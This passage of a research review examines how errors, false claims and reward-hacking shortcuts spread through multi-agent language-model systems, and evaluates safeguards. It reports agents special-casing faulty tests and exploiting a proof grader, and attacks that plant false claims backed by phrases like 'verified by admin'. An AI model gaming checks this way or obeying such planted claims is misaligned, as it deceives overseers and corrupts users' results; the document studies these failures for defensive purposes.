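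Wynn and colleagues promised agents a payoff for each correct answer, which might stop them from switching answers merely to be agreeable. Switches from right to wrong did not fall significantly, and in many cases there were more of them. An agent that treats its peers' disagreement as evidence of its own error would follow them even if its only goal were to answer correctly.

Hao and colleagues instead told agents to change their answers only if they could identify a concrete reason why their first answer was wrong. They gave this instruction in the fifth of cases where a statistical model predicted the agent was most likely to follow its peers. Harmful switches fell by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable change in accuracy. The same instruction raised accuracy by 15 points when the researchers used the answer key to give it only to agents that were right and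 at high risk of following their peers. A working system has no answer key, so it cannot select agents this way.

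## How an error travels along a chain of agents

Unlike agents in a debate, agents in a chain usually have no other answers to compare with the one they receive. Errors may build up, level off or die out, depending on how often hand-offs introduce and remove them.

### A simple model of hand-offs

The following model is an illustration and does not describe any real system. A message passes from agent to agent, and at each point it is either right or wrong. Each hand-off spoils a right message with probability *e* and repairs a wrong one with probability *d*. Let *w* be the probability that the message is wrong before a hand-off. Afterwards it is wrong either because the agent failed to repair it or because the agent spoiled a right one:

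**new w = w(1 − d) + (1 − w)e = e + (1 − e − d)w**

The probability stops changing when the new *w* equals the old one, which happens at *w* = *e*/(*e* + *d*). Each hand-off multiplies the distance from this level by 1 − *e* − *d*. If the message starts out right, then after *n* hand-offs:

**wₙ = e/(e + d) × [1 − (1 − e − d)ⁿ]**

The table shows the share of wrong messages when *e* is 0.05.

| Chance of repair (*d*) | Right at the start, after five hand-offs | Wrong at the start, after five hand-offs | In the long run |
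|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 15% | 39% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 8% | 8% |

Without repair, errors only accumulate. Even a modest chance of repair puts a ceiling on them, and a good chance keeps the ceiling low.

In the middle row, the wrong share approaches 20% whether the first message is right or wrong, so two experiments on the same chain could seem to disagree. A researcher who plants an error sees the share fall from 100% to 39% and might conclude that the chain filters out mistakes. Another who starts with a correct message sees it rise from 0% to 15% and might conclude that the chain creates them.

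The model assumes that every hand-off has the same chance of repairing an error, regardless of earlier hand-offs. Agents built on the same language model break this assumption, because one copy often accepts an error that another has made. Suppose *d* is 0.6 because the language model always recognises 60% of its errors and never recognises the other 40%. The first hand-off then repairs every existing error that the agents can recognise, and later hand-offs repair none of the rest. Leaving aside new errors, a mistake survives three hand-offs 40% of the time, compared with 0.4³, or about 6%, if each agent had an independent chance of catching it. When new errors are included, a chain that starts out correct is wrong 12% of the time after five hand-offs instead of 8%, and about a third of the time after twenty. The error rate keeps rising as the chain gets longer, because errors that no agent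 can recognise accumulate.

Whether an agent repairs an error also depends on what the message it receives still contains. In the textbook publisher's chain, *d* was lowest for the editor, which received only the conclusion.

Corrections can also arrive late. *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (Itkin, 2026) models verifiers whose checks take time, during which a false claim can spread. In experiments with five open models, the agents' beliefs swung back and forth, as the theory predicted. The swings disappeared when the agents gave factual answers grounded in evidence. In those cases, once an answer was right, it stayed right, so *e* in the hand-off model was zero.

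### Spread through a network

The hand-off model follows one message along one path, whereas *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models a network in which an agent may read the output of several others. It represents the system as a dependency graph, with an arrow from agent *j* to agent *i* if *i* reads what *j* writes. In the corresponding table, *A*, the entry *aᵢⱼ* is 1 if there is an arrow from *j* to *i* and 0 otherwise.

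The model tracks a single falsehood. An agent has adopted it if its output states the falsehood or depends on it, and *sᵢ(t)* is the probability that agent *i* has done so by round *t*. In the next round:

**sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − βaᵢⱼsⱼ(t))]**

Here *β* is the probability that one message carrying the falsehood leads its reader to adopt it, and *δ* is the probability that an agent drops the falsehood in a given round. The product (∏) is the probability that none of the messages an agent reads persuades it. If *β* is 0.37 and an agent reads messages from two others that have certainly adopted the falsehood, it adopts the falsehood with probability 1 − 0.63², or 0.60. This calculation assumes that the two messages act independently, which is again doubtful when the same model wrote both. The equation also has no term like *e*, because in this model no agent makes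 a new mistake.

While few agents have adopted the falsehood, the equation is almost linear, and this gives an early-warning criterion. The falsehood should grow if:

**βρ(A) > δ**

The risk score *R* = *βρ(A)*/*δ* expresses the same condition, and the error grows when *R* is above 1. Here *ρ(A)* is the spectral radius of the table *A*, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. It measures how fast the number of routes through the network grows with each hand-off. In a mesh of five agents, every agent reads the other four, so *ρ(A)* is 4. In a star, a hub writes to four workers, who write back only to the hub. The number of routes quadruples every two hand-offs, which averages to doubling at each one, so *ρ(A)* is 2.

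Xie and colleagues estimated *β* and *δ* from 20 trials with five agents in each layout.

| Layout | *β* | *ρ(A)* | *βρ(A)* | *δ* | Agents reached by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 2 | 1.34 | 0.000 | 100% |
| Mesh | 0.37 | 4 | 1.48 | 0.025 | 98% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0 | 0 | 0.005 | 92% |

The criterion fails for the one-way chain. Every route ends at the final agent, so *ρ(A)* is 0 and the criterion predicts no growth, yet the signal reached 92% of the agents. The criterion detects errors that circulate and reinforce themselves, but an error can also do damage just by passing down the chain, so a low *R* is not a sign that a pipeline is safe. Xie and colleagues call the score a heuristic and warn against using it as a calibrated prediction.

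The estimates also have little to do with belief, because the planted signal in these trials was a meaningless random codeword and an agent counted as "infected" if it repeated the codeword exactly. An agent has no reason to correct a codeword that makes no claim, so a *δ* close to zero is unsurprising. When the researchers fitted the model to logs of real attacks, *δ* was still at most 0.02, but the fit was much looser. The predicted share of infected agents was typically off by about 17 percentage points, compared with 3 to 7 in the codeword trials.

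### Three weaknesses in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues then tested six software frameworks for building agent systems. LangChain and MetaGPT arrange agents in a chain, LangGraph and CrewAI in a star, and AutoGen and CAMEL in a mesh. Each team had three or four agents, including a reviewer. The researchers planted the error in the first agent's instructions, as a plausible but outdated notice about moving a data source.

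The first reported weakness is amplification. A plausible but outdated notice spread to every agent in five frameworks and to 89% of agents in LangChain, even with reviewers in place. But models are trained to follow instructions, and a reviewer can hardly tell that such a notice is outdated without outside information. The test is therefore weak evidence of how far a visible mistake would spread.

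Their attack experiments are more informative on that point, because they put the false claim in an ordinary message. The claim rarely reached the final product when it was stated plainly, although it reached it in 47% of MetaGPT's runs on logic and calculation problems. As with GPT-4 in LoFa, an appeal to authority was often enough to get the claim accepted. When the message added a phrase such as "per company policy" or "verified by admin", the claim reached the final product in 85% to 100% of runs in five of the frameworks and 32% to 52% in CrewAI. CrewAI and LangGraph both use a star layout, so the layout alone does not explain the results.

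The second weakness is that an error's spread depends on the layout. In the two star frameworks, an error that started at the hub reached every agent. When it started with a worker, the infection rate was 10% in LangGraph and 16% in CrewAI. Under the equation, with a single *β* for every link and almost no correction, the error would eventually reach every agent from either starting point. The gap suggests that the hubs passed on few of the workers' errors, while the workers accepted nearly everything the hubs sent them.

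The third is consensus inertia, Xie and colleagues' term for the way agreement hardens as later work builds on the error. They corrected the error at step 2, 4 or 6 and counted 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 "polluted rounds", respectively. However, this measure includes the faulty work done before the correction, so it would rise with delay even if a late correction worked perfectly. To show hardening, they would have needed to compare the final products after early and late corrections.

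All the errors in these experiments were planted. Xie and colleagues also built a protective layer that screens messages between agents. The next section covers this layer along with the other safeguards.

### When each agent rewrites the answer

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, let the models make their own mistakes in its main runs. It ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three on ten topics, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each agent read the original prompt and all earlier responses, then wrote its own response.

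The researchers split every response into separate claims. A program compared each claim with a set of verified facts, a language model judged how well supported it was, and a weighted average of the two gave a "hallucination score" between 0 and 1. The amplification factor compares the ends of the chain:

**amplification factor = last agent's score ÷ first agent's score**

A factor below 1 means that the score fell along the chain.

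| Chain | First agent's score | Last agent's score | Amplification factor | First agent's factual accuracy | Last agent's factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 0.413 | 0.345 | 0.84 | 0.795 | 0.790 |
| Three agents | 0.422 | 0.272 | 0.64 | 0.789 | 0.769 |

Errors fell by the main measure, but so did factual accuracy, and both fell further in the longer chain. This could happen partly because the measure is a score that doesn't track only the share of false claims. It also includes a penalty for resembling known kinds of error. The formula never lets that penalty reach zero, so even a perfectly supported claim scores above 0.

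Jamshidi and colleagues also followed individual claims from one agent to the next. In 54.6% of these transitions, the next agent corrected or weakened a faulty claim, and in 7.3% it made the fault worse. In another 15.2%, it deleted a claim or "overcorrected" one that had been right. A response can therefore become safer partly because it contains less information, which is a problem if the next agent needs the missing fact.

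The order of the models could also explain the falling score. GPT-5.3's average score matches the average for all first agents to six decimal places, and Llama 3's matches the average for all third agents. GPT-5.3 therefore almost certainly went first in every chain, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 third. The score may have fallen because later agents improved the text, or because Llama 3 scores lower than GPT-5.3 in any position. Rotating the models through the three positions would distinguish between these explanations.

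Average scores also differed more between topics than between the first and last agents, ranging from 0.265 for photosynthesis to 0.487 for black holes. A single model that could consult retrieved documents was more accurate (0.798) than the three-agent chain (0.769).

### False claims kept in memory and on file

Many agents keep notes between tasks, and many systems give them a shared store of documents. A stored error can later reach an agent that never interacted with its author. Xu, An and colleagues (2026) studied this as a "Mandela effect", a false memory that many people share.

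A later paper, *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), examines how such claims spread in groups of six agents. In each group, one agent, the fabricator, promoted a false claim, such as that the pop group IVE had added a member named Sohwa. The other five were "honest", meaning only that nobody had told them to favour the claim. In each of ten rounds, an agent searched a simulated web, read its neighbours' messages and its own memory, and then accepted the claim, rejected it or said it was uncertain. An honest agent that accepted the claim published an article supporting it, which others could find in the next round.

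When asked directly about 540 claims, the ten models tested accepted at most 9.1% of them. After ten rounds, honest agents accepted between 33.7% and 96.0%, depending on the model and on who could message whom. Averaged over three messaging layouts, the rate was 35% for Claude Sonnet 5, 40% for Claude Opus 5, 50% for GPT-5.5 and 94.5% for Qwen3-32B. Within the Qwen family, the smallest model accepted the fewest claims.

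Acceptance of the claims also held steady after the fabricator stopped writing. In a test with two small models, the fabricator stopped at round 5, but its articles and the other agents' memories remained. By round 10, acceptance had changed by no more than 0.8 percentage points at any level of plausibility.

Memory seems the obvious culprit, but a further test with Qwen3-8B points to the shared articles.

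| What the agents could use | Claims accepted |
|---|---|
| Memory only | 6.6% |
| Conversation only | 27.5% |
| Conversation and memory | 29.8% |
| Web search only | 85.0% |
| Web search and memory | 86.0% |
| All three | 84.4% |

The first row is not a fair test of memory, since an agent without messages or search results has little to remember. The other rows are better evidence, and in them adding memory to conversation or search raised acceptance by only one or two points. To measure how long agents will go on accepting a false claim from memory alone, the researchers would have to let them accept it and then delete the articles.

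Passing the claim from agent to agent mattered less than the design suggests. Acceptance stayed high even when honest agents never published anything, and the final acceptance rates were similar in all three layouts for most models. Agents seem to have accepted the claim mainly because they all searched the same web and found the same false article. The groups were similar in this way to the MINT debates in which all three agents had read the false passage.

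Accepting some of these claims was reasonable. The background pages never mentioned the invented singer, and pop groups do add members, so the agents had some evidence for the claim and none against it. Accepting the impossible claims is harder to excuse. One was about the largest prime number, which does not exist, so an agent could reject it without a search. The four Qwen models still accepted 82% of the impossible claims on average, compared with 98% of the most plausible ones.

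The fabricator's model also mattered. Claude Opus 5 agents accepted 47% of the claims when the fabricator also ran on Opus 5 and everyone could message everyone, but 10% when it ran on the small Qwen3-8B. The comparison is rough because the second test used 100 of the claims. It agrees with LoFa's finding that a model's resistance depends on which model writes the arguments.

Accepted claims also affected later work. According to 机器之心's *AI也会「以讹传讹」* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, the researchers asked the honest agents for three recommendations on topics where an invented item could plausibly appear. The invented item appeared in 13% to 76% of the answers, depending on the model and whether it searched again. When the item appeared, it came first at least 65% of the time.

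### A shortcut that other agents copied

Agents can pass on methods as well as claims. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied programming problems in which one faulty test always failed correct code. The instructions forbade code written only to pass a test. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code and failing or by reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that detected the faulty test's input and returned the answer needed to pass. Researchers call this shortcut *reward hacking* because it earns a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

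Nothing was planted in the first team experiment. Working alone, 7% of agents running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated. In teams that shared a record of submitted code, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When their instructions included that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents whose instructions left it out.

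In later rounds, 94% of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The problems themselves could explain some of this difference, because a problem that leads one agent to cheat may lead the next to cheat too. Vaid therefore ran further experiments that planted accepted cheats in the record and varied only how many there were.

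| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |

By contrast, when Claude Opus 5.5 could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never cheated. It was the only Anthropic model in the experiments, and Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found Claude Opus 4.7 copying such shortcuts far more often than GPT-5.5. The ranking of models may therefore depend on the setting.

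Breaking a rule isn't in itself a reasoning error, but the agents' explanations often contained one. The agents treated the acceptance label as evidence that the shortcut was allowed. The label showed only that the code had passed an automatic test, and the instructions still prohibited the shortcut. The publisher's editor made a similar mistake with the words "source confirmed".

A misread label cannot fully explain the copying, however. When an AI reviewer checked the code, it approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat copied the approach. Vaid suggests that the record also gave agents a method that worked, since no honest solution could pass the faulty test.

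One comparison provides the evidence of hardening that *From Spark to Fire* lacks, because a correction was much less effective when the record marked the cheat as accepted. In both conditions, an honest agent posted the same warning about the faulty test in the team's chat. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record left the cheat unlabelled, and 82% cheated when it marked the cheat as accepted.

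Vaid also planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours without any labels. On one problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for those without one. On a second problem, with the same model and the same kind of network, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

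How agents handed over their work also affected how often they cheated. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then moved to a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Losing detail at the hand-off helped in this case, because the notes carried over little of the bad example.

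### Errors that nobody planted

Planting an error lets researchers control where it starts and study how it spreads and is repaired, but it cannot show how often agents make such an error themselves, which is *e* in the hand-off model. All the results from *From Spark to Fire* and from Yu and colleagues, and most of Vaid's, come from planted errors. The evidence on errors that were not planted comes mainly from Jamshidi and colleagues' chains, where the order of the models makes the result hard to interpret, and from Vaid's first-round cheating, where a single sentence in the instructions accounted for most of the difference.

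A few cases also come from larger systems. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a study in which Google DeepMind gave 100 agents 71 mathematical conjectures to prove. One agent found a flaw in the program that graded the proofs, and the exploit spread through the agents' shared library in 27 minutes. About a quarter of the agents responded by auditing the work, boycotting it or filing complaints. Vaid notes that the agents that reported the cheating could not stop it.

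The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a swarm of OpenAI agents in which some used exploits that others had suggested on a message board. It cautions that how strongly the behaviour spread between agents is still unclear. An agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so many of the agents that seemed to copy others may have been inclined to cheat from the start.

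## Which safeguards reduce the damage

In the DeepMind case, the agents that reported the cheating had no power to stop it. A checker that can block or change messages has that power, but it can also do harm because it will stop some correct messages.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose agents exchange 1,000 messages, of which 5% are wrong. A checker catches 80% of the wrong messages but also flags 10% of the correct ones.

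| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong messages | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Correct messages | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Of the checker's 135 flags, 40 are right, or about 30%. The checker judges 895 of the 1,000 messages correctly, but most of its flags are false alarms because far more messages are correct than contain errors.

How much this matters depends on what happens to flagged messages. If the system blocks them, the error rate among the remaining messages falls from 5% to 1.2%, but the agents lose 95 correct messages, some of which may have corrected earlier mistakes. If a person reviews them, that person reads 135 messages to find 40 errors.

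A verifier that may rewrite the messages it flags can leave a system with more errors than it started with. Suppose 50 messages are wrong, and the verifier flags 40 of them along with 95 correct ones. Its rewriting repairs 70% of the flagged wrong messages, which removes 28 errors. If it also spoils 20% of the flagged correct messages, it adds 19 errors, and the total falls from 50 to 41. If it spoils 40% of them, it adds 38, and the total rises to 60. The higher rate is a real possibility because a model that believes a message contains an error may well find something to change.

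A second check before any rewriting would help. If the second checker is equally accurate and makes independent mistakes, it confirms 32 of the 40 real errors and about 10 of the 95 false alarms, so 77% of the remaining flags are correct. A copy of the first checker would probably repeat many of its false alarms.

The share of wrong messages also affects how useful the flags are. If half the messages were wrong, 89% of the same checker's flags would be right. Experiments that plant an error in every run are closer to this case than to ordinary work, so they can overstate how well a safeguard would work in practice.

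### A warning sentence and a late verifier

The simplest safeguard is to add one sentence to the agents' instructions. In some of the MINT debates, Becker and colleagues warned agents that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three agents had read the false passage, the warning clearly raised accuracy in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. Only Llama's debates on factual questions did not benefit. The largest gain was 18 percentage points when the debate ended in a vote and 28 under the last-speaker rule.

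When one agent was misinformed, the warning improved results by 6 to 10 points on the common-sense questions and in GPT-OSS's ethics debates. In the other cases, the two well-informed agents usually outvoted the misinformed one without the warning.

The warning might also make agents distrust true information. When the passage was true, or when there was no passage, accuracy under voting changed by between −6 and +3 points, and none of these changes was statistically reliable. But each figure comes from only 98 to 148 questions, too few to rule out a small loss. If false passages reached the whole group in 5% of debates, an 18-point gain in those debates would add 0.9 points to overall accuracy, and even a one-point loss in the other 95% would cancel it.

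Becker and colleagues also tried using one extra model call per debate for a verifier that listed unsupported claims just before the vote. When one agent was misinformed, the verifier changed 2% to 25% of the final answers but never raised accuracy. On the ethics questions, it lowered accuracy by 7 points for Llama and 8 for GLM.

They conclude that the verifier came too late, because the agents had already stated their solutions, and that a remedy has to be part of the discussion itself. This is plausible, but they did not test an earlier verifier. There was some damage to repair, since the warning recovered several points on the common-sense questions with the same number of misinformed agents. False alarms may also have contributed. People rarely cite a source for an ethical judgement, so a list of unsupported claims could discredit good reasons along with bad ones.

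### Tracing claims from agent to agent

The protective layer that Xie and colleagues built for *From Spark to Fire* acts earlier, on each message before the next agent reads it. A language model splits the message into single claims. A smaller model then compares each claim with a record of claims that the system has already confirmed, and gives it one of three labels:

- Green claims follow from the record, and the layer passes them on.
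- Red claims contradict the record. The layer returns the message to its author with the conflicting evidence and an instruction to rewrite it.
- Yellow claims neither follow from the record nor contradict it.

The layer's three modes treat yellow claims differently. The fast mode tags them as uncertain, passes them on, and keeps them out of the confirmed record. The balanced mode checks yellow claims from influential agents, such as those that summarise or decide, and the strict mode checks every yellow claim. For these checks, a language model consults a knowledge base that the researchers built. If a claim is still red after a set number of rewrites, the layer removes it so the agents do not get stuck.

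In the textbook publisher's chain, such a layer would have split the analyst's note into one claim about sand and another about silicon in the crust. The quotation could confirm only the first. If the smaller model had detected that the second claim did not follow, that claim would have stayed yellow, and the editor would not have received it as "source confirmed".

Xie and colleagues tested the layer on three frameworks and compared it with three other safeguards. In the first, each agent reviewed its own message before sending it. The second, AGrail, screened whole messages, and the third checked whether each hand-off followed a permitted route.

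Xie and colleagues planted three versions of the false claim: one stated plainly, one backed by an appeal to company policy, and one presented as the remedy for an invented security emergency. The plain version often failed even without a safeguard, so including it makes the safeguards look more effective in the published averages. The first two columns of the table therefore average the published results for only the two disguised versions. The costs are Xie and colleagues' own averages for all three.

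| Safeguard | False claim kept out of the result | Usable result without the false claim | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 6% | 6% | 12,700 | 92 |
| AGrail | 69% | 1% | 19,900 | 99 |
| Route checks | 68% | 2% | 13,300 | 65 |
| Tracing layer, fast | 86% | 84% | 21,200 | 150 |
| Tracing layer, balanced | 90% | 89% | 30,800 | 180 |
| Tracing layer, strict | 93% | 91% | 57,600 | 218 |

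A safeguard needs to be scored on both how often it blocks a false claim and how often it leaves a usable result. AGrail and the route checks kept the false claim out of about two-thirds of the results, but they did so mostly by stopping the work and almost never left a usable result. Self-review left the workflow intact, but the agents rarely noticed the claim.

The token counts cover only runs that ended in a usable result without the false claim. If the failed runs used about as many tokens as the successful ones, self-review would need about 40,000 tokens for each such result across all three attacks, and the fast mode about 24,000. The layer has this advantage only while the system is under attack. In ordinary work, it would still use more tokens than self-review but have fewer errors to catch.

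The layer was less reliable in LangGraph. In fast mode, it kept out only 58% of the claims that appealed to company policy. It kept out 77% of the claims about a security emergency in all three modes, so checking every uncertain claim kept out no more of them than passing uncertain claims on with a tag.

Removing parts of the layer showed that detection alone gave almost no protection. Without blocking and rewriting, the layer kept the false claim out in only 3% of runs, about the same as the 2% with no protection, although it used nearly five times as many tokens. When the layer worked on whole messages instead of single claims, it succeeded in 40% of runs.

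However, every run in these comparisons contained a planted claim, so the usable results show that the layer did not usually ruin the work, but not how many correct claims it would send back or remove when nothing was wrong. The layer also depends on a knowledge base, which a company can compile for its own software and policies but nobody can compile for an open question. A false claim that enters the confirmed record could also do lasting harm, because the layer would then mark as red any true claim that contradicts it.

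### Correcting messages with the task in mind

Li, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems*, present ARGUS, a two-stage system that needs no extra training. It uses reasoning about the task's goal to identify and correct misleading information in the agents' messages.

An agent that knows the goal can catch errors that a source check would miss. In the publisher's chain, for example, a corrector that knew the question could have noticed that the sentence about sand did not answer it.

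To test ARGUS, Li and colleagues built a set of realistic tasks called MisinfoTask and injected misinformation in several ways. ARGUS reduced their "misinformation toxicity" score by about 28% on average and raised the task success rate under attack by about 10%. The 10% appears to be a relative gain, so the rise in percentage points would be smaller.

ARGUS is a verifier that is allowed to rewrite messages, so the calculation with 1,000 messages applies to it. The two headline figures are for systems under attack, so to judge ARGUS for ordinary use, a designer would also need to know how often it alters correct messages.

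### Advice addressed to one agent

Bao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Answer Sharing*, tried to improve the discussion itself. In an ordinary debate, no agent has to explain to a particular peer where that peer went wrong. Their method, TrueMAD, adds a stage between reading and revising in which each agent writes a separate note to each of the others about the recipient's reasoning. The agent can use the note to point out a faulty step, defend a sound one, fill a gap or ask a question. The recipient then revises its answer and may ignore the advice.

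The main tests used four copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 2025 model, on 90 competition maths problems, 198 graduate-level science questions and 200 questions about common misconceptions. Two control methods made the same number of extra model calls. In one, agents received notes, not addressed to anyone, about the group's answers. In the other, each agent wrote three critiques of its own answer. The table gives the average percentage of agents with the right answer.

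| Questions | One agent | Ordinary debate | General notes | Self-criticism | TrueMAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 23.1 | 29.8 | 31.5 | 33.3 | 35.4 |
| Graduate science | 52.8 | 54.1 | 56.4 | 54.6 | 58.0 |
| Common misconceptions | 77.2 | 77.9 | 77.1 | 75.2 | 79.3 |

TrueMAD beat ordinary debate by an average of 3.6 points and the general notes by 2.6, so extra computation probably explains about one point of the gain. Bao and colleagues caution that the methods started from different first answers, so the comparison is less exact. Telling agents to evaluate their peers' reasoning critically, without addressed notes, improved on ordinary debate by only about half a point.

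Bao and colleagues also measured whether agents changed their answers for the better, dividing the chance that a wrong agent became right by the chance that a right agent became wrong. On the maths problems, TrueMAD raised this ratio from 0.85 to 1.96. Hao and colleagues had found that reading peers' reasoning made agents more willing to switch answers but no better at choosing when to switch. Advice about a specific argument seems to improve that choice.

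Whether a ratio of 1.96 is high enough for debate to help depends on how accurate the agents already are. Under the condition given earlier, agents that are right 30% of the time gain whenever the ratio is above 0.43, which even ordinary debate exceeds. Agents that are right 78% of the time need a ratio above 3.5. Consistent with this, TrueMAD's gains were smallest on the questions about misconceptions, where the agents were most accurate at the start. Its gains were larger than average, about 7 points over ordinary debate, on questions that at least half the agents had first answered incorrectly.

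With four agents and five rounds of answers, ordinary debate takes 20 model calls. TrueMAD takes 68 because it adds 12 notes before each of the four revisions. On the questions about misconceptions, a strict majority of its agents was right 78.0% of the time, less than one percentage point above a single agent that made one call. The main comparison also omits voting among many independent answers, which matched or beat debate in most of Choi and colleagues' tests.

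None of the agents had received false material, so these results concern the agents' own mistakes. A misinformed agent would also write notes to its peers and might spread the error through them. A note addressed to a peer could easily contain plausible but wrong reasoning about the exact question, which was the most persuasive kind of message in Hao and colleagues' experiment.

### Training agents to resist and to accept

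Instructions and extra agents don't change the model itself. As an alternative, Becker and colleagues point to training, citing *Teaching models to balance resisting and accepting persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2025), which studies how to train models to resist harmful persuasion while still accepting helpful corrections.

An example shows why the training needs both aims. Suppose an agent starts with the right answer 70% of the time. In discussion, it corrects 40% of its wrong answers and gives up 20% of its right ones. It gains 12 percentage points and loses 14, so its accuracy falls to 68%.

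If training teaches the agent only to resist, it may stop changing its answer altogether. Its accuracy then returns to 70%, the same as with no discussion, and the computation spent on discussion is wasted. If the trained agent instead abandons only 5% of its right answers and still corrects 40% of its wrong ones, its accuracy rises to 78.5%.

Hao and colleagues' instruction to switch only for a concrete reason reduced helpful switches as well as harmful ones.

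### Suspicion and openness

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tested both sides of this problem on the company's Claude models. In the first experiment, a listener agent used reports from four scripted scouts to make 10 to 15 decisions about a world it could not see, such as which route to take. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered. The scouts' reports overlapped, so an attentive listener could catch the liar when other scouts contradicted it. Nobody told the listener that a source might be unreliable.

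Newer models generally did better. Mythos 5, the strongest model, stayed near 85% accuracy on route decisions as the liar lied more often, while the two Sonnet models fell to 62%.

In the second experiment, which rewarded openness, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all the agents knew favoured the wrong option, but other facts, known only to individual agents, together supported the right one. To succeed, those agents had to mention their facts, and the others had to trust these facts over the apparent consensus.

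Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes. Groups of the other models did so in 17% to 36%, which is worse than guessing, because the shared facts favored a wrong choice. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups failed because of how their agents shared and weighed information.

Anthropic argues that making agents generally more suspicious would help them resist the lying scout but might also lead them to dismiss the one colleague who knows something decisive, while making them more trusting would have the opposite effects. The experiments did not test this argument, because they did not vary how suspicious the agents were. Mythos 5 did best on both tests, which suggests that a model can improve at both by judging its sources better.

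Anthropic recommends learning from human institutions that make trust conditional. Courts, for example, discount the testimony of people with an interest in the outcome but still protect a lone witness. One comparison strategy in the scout experiment similarly ignored a scout once two others had contradicted it. This rule would not silence an agent that is the only one to know a fact, because no other agent contradicts it. Xie and colleagues' tracing layer makes the same distinction, returning red claims but letting yellow ones through in fast mode. Agents might still ignore a decisive fact that arrives with an "uncertain" tag.

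Such a rule works only if its sources fail independently. If two scouts had read the same false web page, they would contradict an honest third scout, and the rule would exclude the wrong one. Agents built on the same model are especially prone to such shared errors. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for a branch of their code.

Anthropic also reports that every model it tested understood, in the abstract, that sources have their own incentives and that consensus is not necessarily evidence. The models tended not to act on this unless prompted. A warning like the one in MINT might help newer models too by prompting them to do so, but Anthropic did not test one.

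### Remedies and current models

Most of the evidence on safeguards comes from models well behind the current leaders. Becker and colleagues tested the warning and the verifier on three open-weight models, including Llama 3.3 from 2024. Xie and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, also from 2024, to split messages and check claims. The main figures for ARGUS date from 2025. Bao and colleagues repeated the maths test with GPT-4.1-mini, a stronger model from 2025, and TrueMAD raised its accuracy from 62.9% to 67.3%. Anthropic's study includes much newer models, but it measured their behaviour and did not test a safeguard.

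Better models may need different safeguards. If newer agents made errors in only 1% of their messages, the checker from the first example would catch 8 wrong messages in 1,000 and flag 99 correct ones, so only about 7% of its flags would be right. To keep 30% of its flags right while still catching 80% of the errors, the checker would have to flag only about 2% of correct messages instead of 10%.
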